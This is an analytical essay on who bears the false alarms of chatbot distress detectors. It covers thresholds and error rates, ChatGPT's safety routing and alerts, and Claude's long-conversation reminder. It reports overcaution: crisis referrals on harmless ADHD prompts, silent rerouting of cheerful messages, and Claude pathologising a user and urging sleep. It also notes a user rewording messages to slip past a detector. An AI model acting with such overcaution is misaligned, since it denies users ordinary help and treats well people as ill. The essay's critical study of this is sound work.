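# Who bears the false alarms of chatbot distress detectors

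## How chatbots detect distress and what happens to flagged users

A distress detector is an automated classifier that estimates, from what a person writes to a chatbot, whether that person is in crisis or at risk. Companies with public chatbots run these detectors over ordinary conversations. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses one to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and self-harm. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also tries to recognise psychosis (a loss of contact with reality), mania (abnormally high energy and mood) and unhealthy emotional attachment to the chatbot. If the estimate is high enough, the system may show a helpline number, have a different model write the next reply, or send a message to a friend of the user.

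Detectors miss some people who are in danger and flag others who are not. The harm of missing someone is plain, and OpenAI, Google and others face lawsuits over the suicides of people who had discussed suicide with AI systems, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). The harm from false alarms is harder to see. Most flagged users can turn out not to be at risk, and the mistakes may fall mainly on people who talk to chatbots a great deal, write intensely, have unusual interests or are neurodivergent (for example, autistic people or those with ADHD). Companies have published very little about how often their detectors err for any group, so much of this argument is inferred from other systems.

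### From a message to a flag

Suppose a doctoral student working on a thesis chapter with a chatbot types "I can't do this any more." A classifier gives the message, perhaps together with the earlier conversation, a score of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means the writer is rated more likely to be in distress. The company has set a threshold in advance. If it is 0.5, the message is flagged, meaning that the system acts on the score with some intervention, but if it is 0.7, nothing happens. Lowering the threshold catches more people in danger but also flags more students who are just tired.

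Anthropic trains Claude to notice distress and respond with care. It also runs a separate classifier that determines who sees a helpline banner. In a post on protecting its users' well-being, Anthropic describes this classifier as a small AI model that scans active conversations for moments when further resources could help. Anthropic also reports in the post that Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless test requests on subjects such as suicide prevention research. That figure covers Claude's own replies, and the post gives no error rate for the classifier.

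Some designs check a suspicious message twice. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, built at the company Sword Health. A lightweight classifier reads each user message together with all the earlier ones and labels it safe, self-harm or harm to others. Any message that looks unsafe goes to a "pass-gate", a slower reasoning model meant to filter out metaphor, exaggeration and accounts of past troubles that show no sign of present risk. The system gives the chatbot clinical instructions only if the pass-gate confirms the risk. The chatbot's next reply then asks about safety and offers crisis resources.

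### Measuring the errors

Four measures describe how well a detector performs, and they are easiest to tell apart in a table of counts. In this invented example, 100 of 10,000 users are truly at risk, and the detector flags 90 of them along with 198 of the other 9,900.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not at risk | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

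The base rate is the share of the group that is at risk, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of people at risk whom the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of people not at risk whom it flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Many papers instead report the complement, specificity, which in this case is 98%. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged people who are actually at risk, here 90 of 288, or 31%.

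The false positive rate is easily mistaken for the share of flags that are wrong. In this table, the false positive rate is 2%, but 69% of flags are wrong. In a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. It compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

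Sensitivity and the false positive rate are best reported together, because moving the threshold changes both. A detector that flagged everybody would have perfect sensitivity but a false positive rate of 100%. Misuse detection, a related problem, provides a real example. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 judged each conversation for harmful requests right after replying. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier marked as potentially harmful, at a false positive rate of 1%. Because the test compared the model with another classifier, it would not reveal mistakes that both systems made.

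Precision measured in a test often doesn't hold in a live service. Areias and colleagues report a precision of 0.92 for their system, compared with the 31% in the table, but they measured it on 400 synthetic conversations, 264 of which psychologists judged to contain real risk. On a general chatbot, where few users are in crisis, the same detector would have a much lower precision even if it were just as good at distinguishing users at risk from those who are not.

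Five licensed psychologists labelled the Sword Health conversations, and a conversation counted as risky if at least one of them saw a risk that called for action. When Areias and colleagues required a majority instead, the same detector's precision for harm to others fell from 0.84 to 0.55, while its results for self-harm hardly changed. Some of what counts as a false alarm is therefore disagreement among clinicians about the same text, and a company running a live service usually has only the text to go on.

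### Message, conversation or history

A detector can assess a single message, a whole conversation, or a user's history across several conversations. This choice determines how much context the detector has and who is exposed to its mistakes.

The message "I can't do this any more" is alarming on its own, but probably not when it follows three hours of work on footnotes. A detector that checks each message separately can also make a mistake on every one, so a person who sends a thousand messages a week has far more chances of being wrongly flagged than one who sends ten, even if the two are equally well. The reported rate of distress also depends on whether users or messages are counted. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of its weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

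Areias and colleagues scored the same system both ways, which makes the effect visible. On single turns its specificity was 0.96 and its sensitivity 0.57. On whole conversations specificity fell to 0.85 and sensitivity rose to 0.92. The likely explanation is accumulation. One flagged turn is enough to mark a conversation, so a 4% error rate on safe turns can grow into a 15% error rate on safe conversations, while a person at risk who slips past on one turn can still be caught on the next. (The low figure for single turns has another cause as well. The psychologists and the system often agreed that a conversation was risky and disagreed about the turn at which the risk began.)

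Heavy users, meaning people with many or very long conversations, could be affected if a detector gets worse as a conversation goes on. Areias and colleagues found no measurable decline with length, but their conversations averaged about 14 turns. Only 47 of the 400 they scored ran to 19 or more, which they say is too few for a firm conclusion. Their test did not cover conversations that continue for weeks.

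Developers have a good reason to read more than one message. *SuiChat-CN* (2026), a benchmark of suicide risk in Chinese group chats, tested how well models recognise different levels of risk when they see only part of a conversation. The models could already recognise harmless cases with 30% of the chat visible, but often could detect suicide attempts, the gravest level, only after seeing most of the conversation. Group chats differ from conversations with a chatbot, so the result may not carry over in full, but it suggests that context helps detect dangers that build slowly and clear people whose worst sentence looks bad in isolation.

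A user's history lets a detector apply the same logic over weeks. A question that looks innocent today may mean something else if the user said last week that they wanted to die. But errors carry over too, so a misread joke can affect a later conversation about something unrelated. People who return often are the most exposed to this, as are those who have recovered from a real crisis and now want help with something ordinary, such as their taxes.

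### What follows a flag

Interventions differ in how far they reach, from a notice that the user can close to a message that somebody else receives.

Claude's helpline banner is one of the milder consequences of being flagged. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, as it stood in November 2026, a detection system separate from Claude displays the banner when a conversation touches on subjects that may be related to distress, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The banner lists local helplines from ThroughLine, which keeps a verified worldwide directory. It may also offer a safety plan, a short personal document listing warning signs, ways of coping and people to call, which the user can write with a free tool from the nonprofit Koko. Anthropic's earlier post on user well-being described helplines and other human support but did not mention the safety plan.

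The user can dismiss the banner, and it won't reappear for about two hours. Anthropic sends no conversations to the helplines or to Koko, and it says that a user's decision about the resources has no consequences for the account. The company openly prefers offering support needlessly to failing to offer it when it is needed. The student only has to click once, but somebody who writes dark fiction all day could see the banner come back three or four times before evening.

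Banners are a large part of what consumer chatbot apps add to the underlying models. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models for an evaluation published in August 2026. It compared the apps with the bare models that developers access through a programming interface. Apart from the banners, the apps were not generally safer.

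Switching models goes further, because it changes the answer itself. In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that when its system detected signs of acute distress, it would soon send some conversations to a reasoning model, whatever model the user had picked. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it replies. OpenAI was testing the switch by the end of that month, and some users noticed and disliked it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). He said that the switch was temporary and happened message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

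OpenAI has changed this routing at least twice since. In October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), it began sending sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, if the user had chosen the automatic setting or a model without extended reasoning. In December 2025 it removed the router from the free plan and Go, its cheapest subscription, but kept it for Plus and Pro. The removal also stopped the forwarding of distressed users on the cheaper plans, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* points out. OpenAI justified the removal by saying that its new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety tests. At the end of October 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explained in detail how users choose models and what happens when they reach a usage limit, but did not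 mention a switch for distress. It is unconfirmed whether any ChatGPT user still gets a different model after a distressed message.

Safety summaries let a flag in one conversation affect later ones. OpenAI introduced them in May 2026, and its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes them as short, factual notes about earlier moments that bear on safety. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, which cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. When they are relevant to a serious concern, ChatGPT uses them to decide whether to calm a conversation down, withhold details or steer the user towards something safer. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited but unspecified time and says it does not use them for general memory or personalisation.

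In OpenAI's tests on simulated high-risk conversations, the summaries improved the rate of safe responses across several conversations by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In ordinary chats, OpenAI found no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. The summaries' accuracy matters more to a wrongly flagged user. Over more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so a summary could be relevant but partly wrong. OpenAI's announcement describes no way for users to read or correct one.

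Trusted Contact is the most serious of the four because it involves another person. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 2026), an adult user can name one other adult, who has a week to accept the invitation. If automated monitoring then detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained people reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a brief message by email, text or app. OpenAI first applied this idea to teenagers, whose parents can receive alerts about signs of acute distress.

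The message does not quote the conversation. It tells the contact that the user discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern, and asks them to get in touch. OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says that no conversation goes to the reviewers and no message goes to the contact unless the user has seen a notice. It also says that a notification may not reflect what the person is feeling.

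Human review should stop many false alarms before they reach a friend or a parent. But even users the reviewers clear have already read a warning that someone may hear about them, and strangers have read their conversation. The number of people affected is unknown. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that in September a reporter, her editor and several other users had never come across the feature, called Trusted Contact, and a colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it. OpenAI told NPR of "good adoption" but gave no numbers, and said the feature did not yet work in ChatGPT's voice mode.

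### Right about the topic, wrong about the person

"False alarm" can mean that a detector misidentified the topic of a conversation or that the flagged user is not in danger, and a flag can be a false alarm in one sense but not the other. According to its protocol for handling suicide risk, Anthropic intends its detector to pick up fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm, as well as requests for advice on helping someone else in distress. If the banner appears when a novelist drafts a chapter in which a character plans to die, the detector has worked as designed, but the flag is wrong if it is taken to mean that the novelist is in danger.

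A company that counts a flag as correct whenever the user was writing about a relevant topic could truthfully report a very low rate of false alarms, even if most people who see its banner don't need it. From here on, a false alarm means a flag on a user who is not at risk, whatever the user was writing about.

Detectors measure by topic partly because a classifier can find mentions of suicide in a text far more easily than it can find suicidal intent in a person. People also sometimes present their own suicidal thoughts as fiction. Transluce found that recent models would still help with creative writing even when details suggested that the story might be about the user's own suicide, so exempting all fiction writers would miss some people in real danger. But topic triggers tend to be broad. OpenAI first described its routing as a response to acute distress, and within weeks Turley was describing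 it as a response to sensitive and emotional topics, a change The Decoder noted at the time. Grief and divorce are emotional topics, but most people who write about them are not in crisis.

Some argue that companies should flag possible distress broadly and accept the false alarms, because an unneeded offer of help does little harm and a missed crisis can end in death. Others hold that wrongly flagged users suffer real harm, and that some groups suffer much more of it than others. A more hopeful view is that better detectors can largely remove this conflict by learning to distinguish novelists and tired students from people in danger.

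## The case for detecting widely and accepting false alarms

One argument for flagging broadly is that a needless banner wastes a few seconds, while a missed crisis may end in a death. Another is that someone planning suicide may have mentioned it only to the chatbot.

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had worked in public health policy, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, best friend and therapist did not know she was suicidal, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), but she had written about it to ChatGPT for months, in a log of nearly 1,800 pages. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. NPR puts that at about 1.35 million people a week, assuming 900 million users. A detector that caught nine in ten of them would still miss 135,000 a week.

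People who hold this view tend to present it as a matter of priorities. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes how Common Sense Media, the advocacy group where Fowler works, tested ChatGPT's alerts to parents. The question behind the test was "How bad would an AI conversation have to get before ChatGPT warned a parent?" OpenAI's footnote about tolerating some false positives sounds more resigned. It appears in a passage about counting rare conversations, so it explains OpenAI's estimates rather than defending any particular intervention. A false positive in a count doesn't affect the user, but the same trade-off applies when a flag triggers a banner or an alert.

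*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls a slight lean towards false alarms "a desirable safety bias". The phrase reflects what the researchers value more than how their own crisis detector behaves, since its results lean the other way. They built the detector to monitor simulated therapy sessions and tested it on 40 Reddit posts, ten for each of four labels: danger to self, danger to others, severe psychological decompensation (a rapid breakdown of mental functioning) and no crisis. It raised no false alarms on the ten harmless posts but missed three crises, all of them decompensation posts that it labelled harmless. Ten harmless posts are also too few to settle much, since a detector that wrongly flagged one in five would get through ten without a mistake about 11% of the time.

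### The rule behind the argument

Decision theory turns this preference into a threshold. Let p be the probability that a user is at risk, C_FP the cost of intervening with somebody who is not, and C_FN the cost of failing to intervene with somebody who is. Intervening is a mistake only if the user is not at risk, so its average cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Holding back is a mistake only if the user is at risk, so its average cost is p × C_FN. Intervening is the cheaper choice when

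p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold for showing a banner depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a needless banner. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the company should show the banner to anyone whose chance of being at risk is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Supporters of wide detection accept that, among people right at that threshold, about 1,000 will see a banner they don't need for each person who does need one.

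Unlike a banner, a message to a relative can reveal something private and damage a relationship. If a miss is only 20 times as bad as a needless alert, the threshold for sending one rises to 1/21, or about 4.8%. The ratios are invented, but by the same reasoning that supports showing banners freely, contacting a family requires far more certainty. *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* (Jackson, 2025) describes OpenAI's human review of parental alerts, which is consistent with this reasoning.

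C_FN is easy to overstate because it is only the harm that the intervention would have prevented, which is usually much less than the harm of a death. ChatGPT recommended 988, the American crisis line, to Rottenberg, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a person who intends to die needs to be connected to a human trained in assessing suicide risk.

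The case for banners remains strong after this correction. Suppose that a banner saves only one in 10,000 of the people at risk who see it. Forty years of life contain more than 1.2 billion seconds, so if a needless banner wastes two seconds, a miss still loses about 63,000 times as much time on average. The case for alerting relatives has no such margin, because a false alert does more harm than wasting a few seconds.

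The rule can also justify showing everybody a banner every week. If 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning, and those signs roughly track real risk, the average user is above a threshold of 0.1% before a detector reads anything. But people would stop reading a banner they saw every week, so the two harms that the formula weighs are not fixed. Each needless banner makes the next one a little less useful to somebody who needs it. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a risk assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of Common Sense Media, similarly warns that a teenager whose chatbot keeps referring them to crisis services over small matters may have stopped reading the referrals by the time they need one. Even somebody who cares only about preventing deaths therefore has a reason to keep false alarms down.

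The formula requires a probability, and a classifier's score of 0.62 is one only if about 62% of users with that score are at risk. Checking this for scores near 0.1% would mean finding out what happened to many thousands of people. The formula also requires a ratio between the harm of a missed case and the harm of a false alarm, and that ratio is disputed. Myers's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* reports that clinicians worked within three frameworks (safety-first, engagement-centred and culturally informed) that are incompatible and cannot be averaged. A clinician whose first concern is to keep a distressed person talking would presumably count an alert that silences them as a serious harm. At present the company chooses the ratio, explicitly or implicitly.

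### Where systems still miss people

Supporters can point to recent tests in which chatbots failed people in danger. But the tests mix cases where the chatbot missed the danger with cases where it detected the danger and did too little, and wider detection helps only with the missed cases.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, October 2026) mainly documents the second. It tested 25 leading models on 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. An AI model drafted a checklist for each conversation, and clinicians revised it. The checklists' 6,901 criteria include recognising the crisis, calming it and giving practical routes to help. Three AI judges marked each reply, and the researchers checked the judges against three clinicians on 75 of the conversations. The best model earned 88.4% of the available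 points and the median model 71.4%. Model answers that clinicians had edited with the checklist in view earned 98.7%.

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step that clinicians had specified for getting the person help. In most of these conversations the model did offer help, but it was generic or incomplete. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of them and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or an emergency service. The other 5.5% offered nothing, which works out at about 2% of all recognised crises.

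Flagging more conversations would do little to improve the replies of a model that has already recognised the crisis. Rein and colleagues also showed models one of their own replies that failed a criterion alongside a reply that met it, and asked which was better to send. Most of the lost points came from criteria that the models could apply correctly when told about them but did not favour when choosing a reply. One model returned an empty answer in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. The filter fired on 34.2% of conversations with an escalating pattern but on only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. Lowering such a filter's threshold would leave more agitated users without an answer and might barely affect the gravest cases.

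DistressBench cannot measure false alarms, because all 718 of its conversations portray somebody in distress. A model that treated every message as a crisis would lose no points for doing so.

Slingshot, which makes the mental health support chatbot Ash, had an AI judge examine 20,000 real conversations, and the judge marked 800 as high-risk, according to MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety*. Ash's safety classifier had flagged 456 of them. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed that 80 were high-risk, so the classifier had missed at least 80. Ash still responded appropriately in 77 of those 80, which left three failures. Because the chatbot can respond well even when the classifier fails, counting only the classifier's misses would exaggerate the danger.

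If the clinicians rejected the remaining 264 conversations, at least 33% of the judge's 800 flags were false alarms. People come to this service to talk about their mental health, and real risk is presumably more common there than on a general chatbot.

Missed distress is better documented in long conversations. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) found that chatbots often responded appropriately to single, clear prompts about mental health but missed warning signs scattered through longer exchanges. The case for wider detection is strongest here, because a separate classifier that reads the whole conversation could detect a pattern the chatbot missed.

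### The test of alerts to parents

The most publicised evidence of missed crises concerns ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that OpenAI introduced in August 2026. They include notifications to parents who have linked their account to their child's. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested these in two ways.

Testers opened more than a dozen accounts with teenage ages and linked each to a parent's account. They played four characters, including a 14-year-old asking for a plan to end her life and a 13-year-old asking how to cut more deeply. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. Every one contained explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent received an alert.

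In the other, testers sent 450 prompts over several weeks from one account registered to a 13-year-old. Child psychiatrists had decided beforehand that 251 of the prompts called for a crisis resource. The linked parent received two alerts, one about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating. Before the launch, a similar account had sent 990 prompts, 541 of them serious enough for a crisis resource. That account also produced two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message.

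ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and said most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. The article also notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI. In Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), a company representative said that linking accounts can take several hours because OpenAI checks the parent's identity, and that once accounts are linked it aims to send alerts in under an hour. The representative asked what would happen if OpenAI connected a teenager to the wrong parent, or to "a bad actor". Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, replied in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that several accounts had been linked for longer than the activation period and still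 produced no alerts.

OpenAI's objection weakens the first test, because the institute concedes that some of the accounts had been linked for less than three hours. It does not apply to the second test, which ran for weeks. But "two alerts from 450 prompts" does not give a detection rate of two in 450, or even two in 251, because all the prompts came from one supposed child, and a system that deliberately warned a parent once about each topic would have produced the same result. After the launch, both alerts arrived within an hour of testing on their topics. The stronger evidence of missed crises is the lack of alerts on the new accounts that had been linked for long enough, but the institute does not say how many there were.

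The institute thinks alerts depend more on a history of sensitive conversations than on the severity of any one message. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework could disclose a crisis for the first time without setting off an alert. Waiting for a pattern would be a reasonable way to avoid frightening parents over a bad joke, and it fits the higher threshold for serious interventions. But it would also miss the sudden crises that parents most expect the feature to catch.

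### Why the law favours flagging

State laws also strengthen the case for detection. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) bars anyone from operating an AI companion without a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm that a user expresses. When the system detects them, it must refer the user to a crisis service. The law took effect in November 2025, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. It applies to systems that simulate a human relationship through sustained, personal conversation, so whether it covers general assistants is open to argument.

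California's SB 243 bars companion chatbots from talking to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. California State Assembly's *SB 1119*, an analysis of a later bill, explains that the protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and that operators must publish details of the protocol. SB 243, as passed by the California Legislature, lets a person injured by a violation sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees.

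Both laws penalize a company for lacking an adequate protocol, not for each person it misses. After a death, though, the missed warning is the obvious evidence that the protocol was inadequate. A user who saw a pointless banner has no comparable claim, because showing it broke no rule. Both laws also base their requirements on what users express, whether or not they are in danger, so a company can comply by referring anyone who voices suicidal thoughts, including someone who is clearly joking.

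California's reporting rules won't correct this. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025). The count includes both needed and needless referrals, so a company that doubled its false alarms could appear more diligent. Operators must also use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation, which might discourage false alarms, since somebody could argue that a detector that flags almost everyone does not qualify. However, that provision sets no acceptable error rate.

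Companies also face legal pressure to detect widely. Families have sued over suicides, and TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that a New Mexico court ordered Meta in August 2026 to overhaul its protections for teenagers, including those involving AI chatbots.

The cost formula shows how far this pressure can lower the threshold. For an alert to a relative, where a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the right threshold is about 4.8%. If lawsuits make the company bear all the harm of a miss, but it bears only a tenth of the harm of a false alarm and the user and family bear the rest, then a miss is 200 times as bad for the company. Its preferred threshold falls to about 0.5%. Companies do bear some of the harm of false alarms, because annoyed users can cancel their subscriptions. But when a user loses a parent's trust after a mistaken alert, that loss never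 appears in the company's accounts.

### Who pays for the false alarms

Even with the harms measured correctly, the formula only adds them up. A million needless banners count the same whether a million people see one each or 10,000 people see a hundred each, although the second is plainly worse for those 10,000.

A supporter could answer that wide detection works like insurance. Anybody might one day be in crisis, so everybody puts up with a few needless banners in return for protection. This is a good argument when the nuisance is small and falls on people roughly in proportion to their risk. It is much weaker for somebody who receives many more false alarms than others for the same protection, without being in any more danger.

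The Youth AI Safety Institute found a small example of misdirected caution in ChatGPT. The institute's experts judged that none of its 30 prompts about ADHD called for a crisis resource, yet ChatGPT offered a resource in response to 27 of them. It offered one for only 74% of the 201 prompts that did call for it. The institute counted anything from a hotline to a general suggestion to seek medical care as a resource, so some of the 27 may have been harmless advice to see a doctor. The test also compared topics of conversation, not users with and without ADHD. Still, making ChatGPT refer people more readily on every topic would not remove the 27 needless referrals, and might add referrals for the other three ADHD prompts.

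A single threshold can be unfair in a less visible way if the detector overestimates risk for some people. Some users might write so intensely that the detector estimates their risk at ten times its true level. At an alert threshold of 4.8%, the company would believe it was accepting about 20 needless messages to relatives for each necessary one, but among these users it would be sending about 200.

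## The case that wrongly flagged users are harmed

Critics of wide detection think a false alarm can do far more harm than wasting the two seconds it takes to close a banner. A chatbot may treat a healthy person as ill. Halfway through a conversation, it may drop the model or tone the person chose without announcing the change or offering a way to appeal. Critics add that people then learn to keep their feelings out of the chat.

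*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most detailed accounts. It surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals about chatbot refusals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. It defined refusals broadly enough to include a polite change of topic.

One man told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, although he could manage a couple when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He found this infantilizing and began to wonder what would happen to what he had disclosed. Another user was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer when ChatGPT said that it could not break curses. A disabled woman objected to replies that suggested a walk outside, saying they could add to a person's distress. She was also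 wary of calling 988, the standard referral, because the line had once checked her location and because a needless call can bring the police to someone's door.

As far as these accounts show, the chatbot did not take any of the three for suicidal. They illustrate what it is like to be misread but provide little evidence of how often distress detectors misread people.

Tang and colleagues also asked both groups to rate examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The users' average was 3.64 and the professionals' was 4.07, both close to neutral. The examples came from news stories and Reddit threads, most of them negative, so typical refusals may be milder. But individual ratings varied widely, and an average near neutral can hide a few serious cases. The professionals generally supported referring people to human care, though one warned that a hopeless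 person could take a refusal to mean that even the AI didn't want to help.

### ChatGPT's unannounced switch

In September 2025, two weeks after OpenAI announced its rerouting for acute distress, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company's principle was to "treat our adult users like adults". On 27 September, users discovered that ChatGPT was passing some of their messages to an undocumented model labelled gpt-5-chat-safety.

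Many of the angriest users were paying for a choice of models. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, reported that they could not turn off the switching between models or easily tell when it happened. One complained that the model menu was now "basically UI theater". Nield compared their situation to watching television with the parental controls locked on and no children in the house, while accepting that OpenAI had a responsibility to vulnerable users.

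Nick Turley of OpenAI responded within about a day. In the statement that Willison reproduced, Turley acknowledged the strong reactions and compared the switch to how ChatGPT already sent hard questions to a reasoning model. He said both were meant to give answers that followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. ChatGPT would name the active model on request, but a user has to suspect a switch before thinking to ask, and someone who gets a slightly stiffer reply may conclude that the chatbot has become colder towards them.

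In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025), Lex, a ChatGPT user, tried to work out what triggered the switch to the safety model. Lex took 48 exchanges with a chatbot persona called Nexus and used the technical data attached to each reply to pick out those the safety model had answered. Lex then sorted the prompts by intent with the help of another AI model.

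None of the rerouted messages that Lex describes in detail sounds distressed. In one, the user described something to Nexus as "a welcome one". In another, the user asked how Nexus's views differed from those of the underlying language model. Lex's best evidence is a pair of requests for a summary. ChatGPT answered "Distil that last reply for me" with the model the user had selected, but it sent "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" to the safety model. Lex concluded that the router was reacting to signs of a personal relationship with the chatbot, whether or not the user was upset.

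These logs are good evidence that a warm, cheerful message could trigger the switch. They don't show how often that happened, because they cover one user with an unusual conversational style. The comparison between the two requests is also weaker than it looks, because they differ in praise, the use of a name and possibly what came before them, and Lex reports no repeated trials. Lex calls the evidence "irrefutable", which is too strong for a single comparison.

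It is also uncertain whether the flags were false alarms. OpenAI looks for unhealthy attachment to the chatbot as well as distress, and affection towards a named persona might be one sign of such attachment. A log isn't enough to establish whether its author's attachment is healthy. Lex does show a gap between how the router behaved and the reason OpenAI had first given for it. Anyone who had read about "acute distress" and then had a compliment rerouted could reasonably infer that ChatGPT had classified them as a person in crisis.

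### Claude's long conversation reminder

The dispute over Claude concerned the long conversation reminder, a block of text that Anthropic was adding to users' messages in 2025 once a conversation had grown long. Anthropic used it to instruct Claude to act as a distress detector. Because length could trigger the reminder, it was added to heavy users' messages whatever they were writing about.

Much of the text dealt with style. Claude was to avoid opening replies with praise, use emojis sparingly, and point out flaws in dubious theories instead of validating them. It was also to look for signs that someone "may unknowingly be experiencing" mania, psychosis, dissociation (feeling cut off from oneself or one's surroundings) or a loss of attachment to reality. If Claude noticed such signs, it was to avoid reinforcing the person's beliefs and share its concerns openly, and it could suggest speaking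 to a professional or a trusted person. It was also to watch for growing detachment from reality in conversations that had begun harmlessly.

The reason for this was that chatbots are known to miss warning signs scattered through long exchanges. But the word "unknowingly" creates a problem for users who are well. If the model is looking for people who don't realise they are ill, a user saying "I'm fine" gives it little reason to stop.

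Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*, makes the angriest case against the reminder. Users could read it in Claude's displayed reasoning, which Fitzgerald compares to a restaurant customer overhearing the manager order a waiter to stop being friendly and watch the table for trouble. According to the article, some users began to doubt their own thinking. One reported that every long conversation with Claude had turned into a discussion of how annoying the reminders were. Fitzgerald calls the psychological harm immediate and devastating, but the evidence is a handful of anonymous reports, with no measurement of users' mental states.

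A fuller account of one night in September 2025 appears on Codependent AI, a site that Mary Vale runs with an AI persona called Simon. At about three in the morning, Claude stopped speaking as Simon, treated what Vale calls her anchor as a possible delusion, and suggested professional help. Vale came back after nine and explained the arrangement in different words, replacing "love" with "recursive loyalty" and "bond" with "identity coupling". Claude resumed the persona and eventually apologised for pathologising her.

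The apology proves little, because the reminder was meant partly to correct a chatbot's readiness to agree with its user. Vale also writes that she was vulnerable that night, so an outsider can't tell whether Claude was wrong to be concerned. Her change of vocabulary is more informative, because she described the same feelings in words the system would accept, and someone in serious trouble could do that too.

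Anthropic does not appear to have announced any change to the reminder. Codependent AI reports secondhand that the company toned it down after a petition in late 2025. The site also quotes a leaked system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) for Claude Opus 4.6, a later model. Under that prompt, Claude should follow the reminder when it is relevant and otherwise carry on as normal. Claude should still watch for mania and psychosis throughout every conversation, but should not treat reasonable disagreement with it as a sign of detachment from reality. This would help a user who was flagged only for an unconventional theory.

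Complaints about unwanted concern continued. In May 2026, Fortune's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (2026) reported that nobody, including Anthropic, seemed to fully understand why Claude was doing this. Because the cause is unknown, the episode can't be blamed on the reminder or on any detector.

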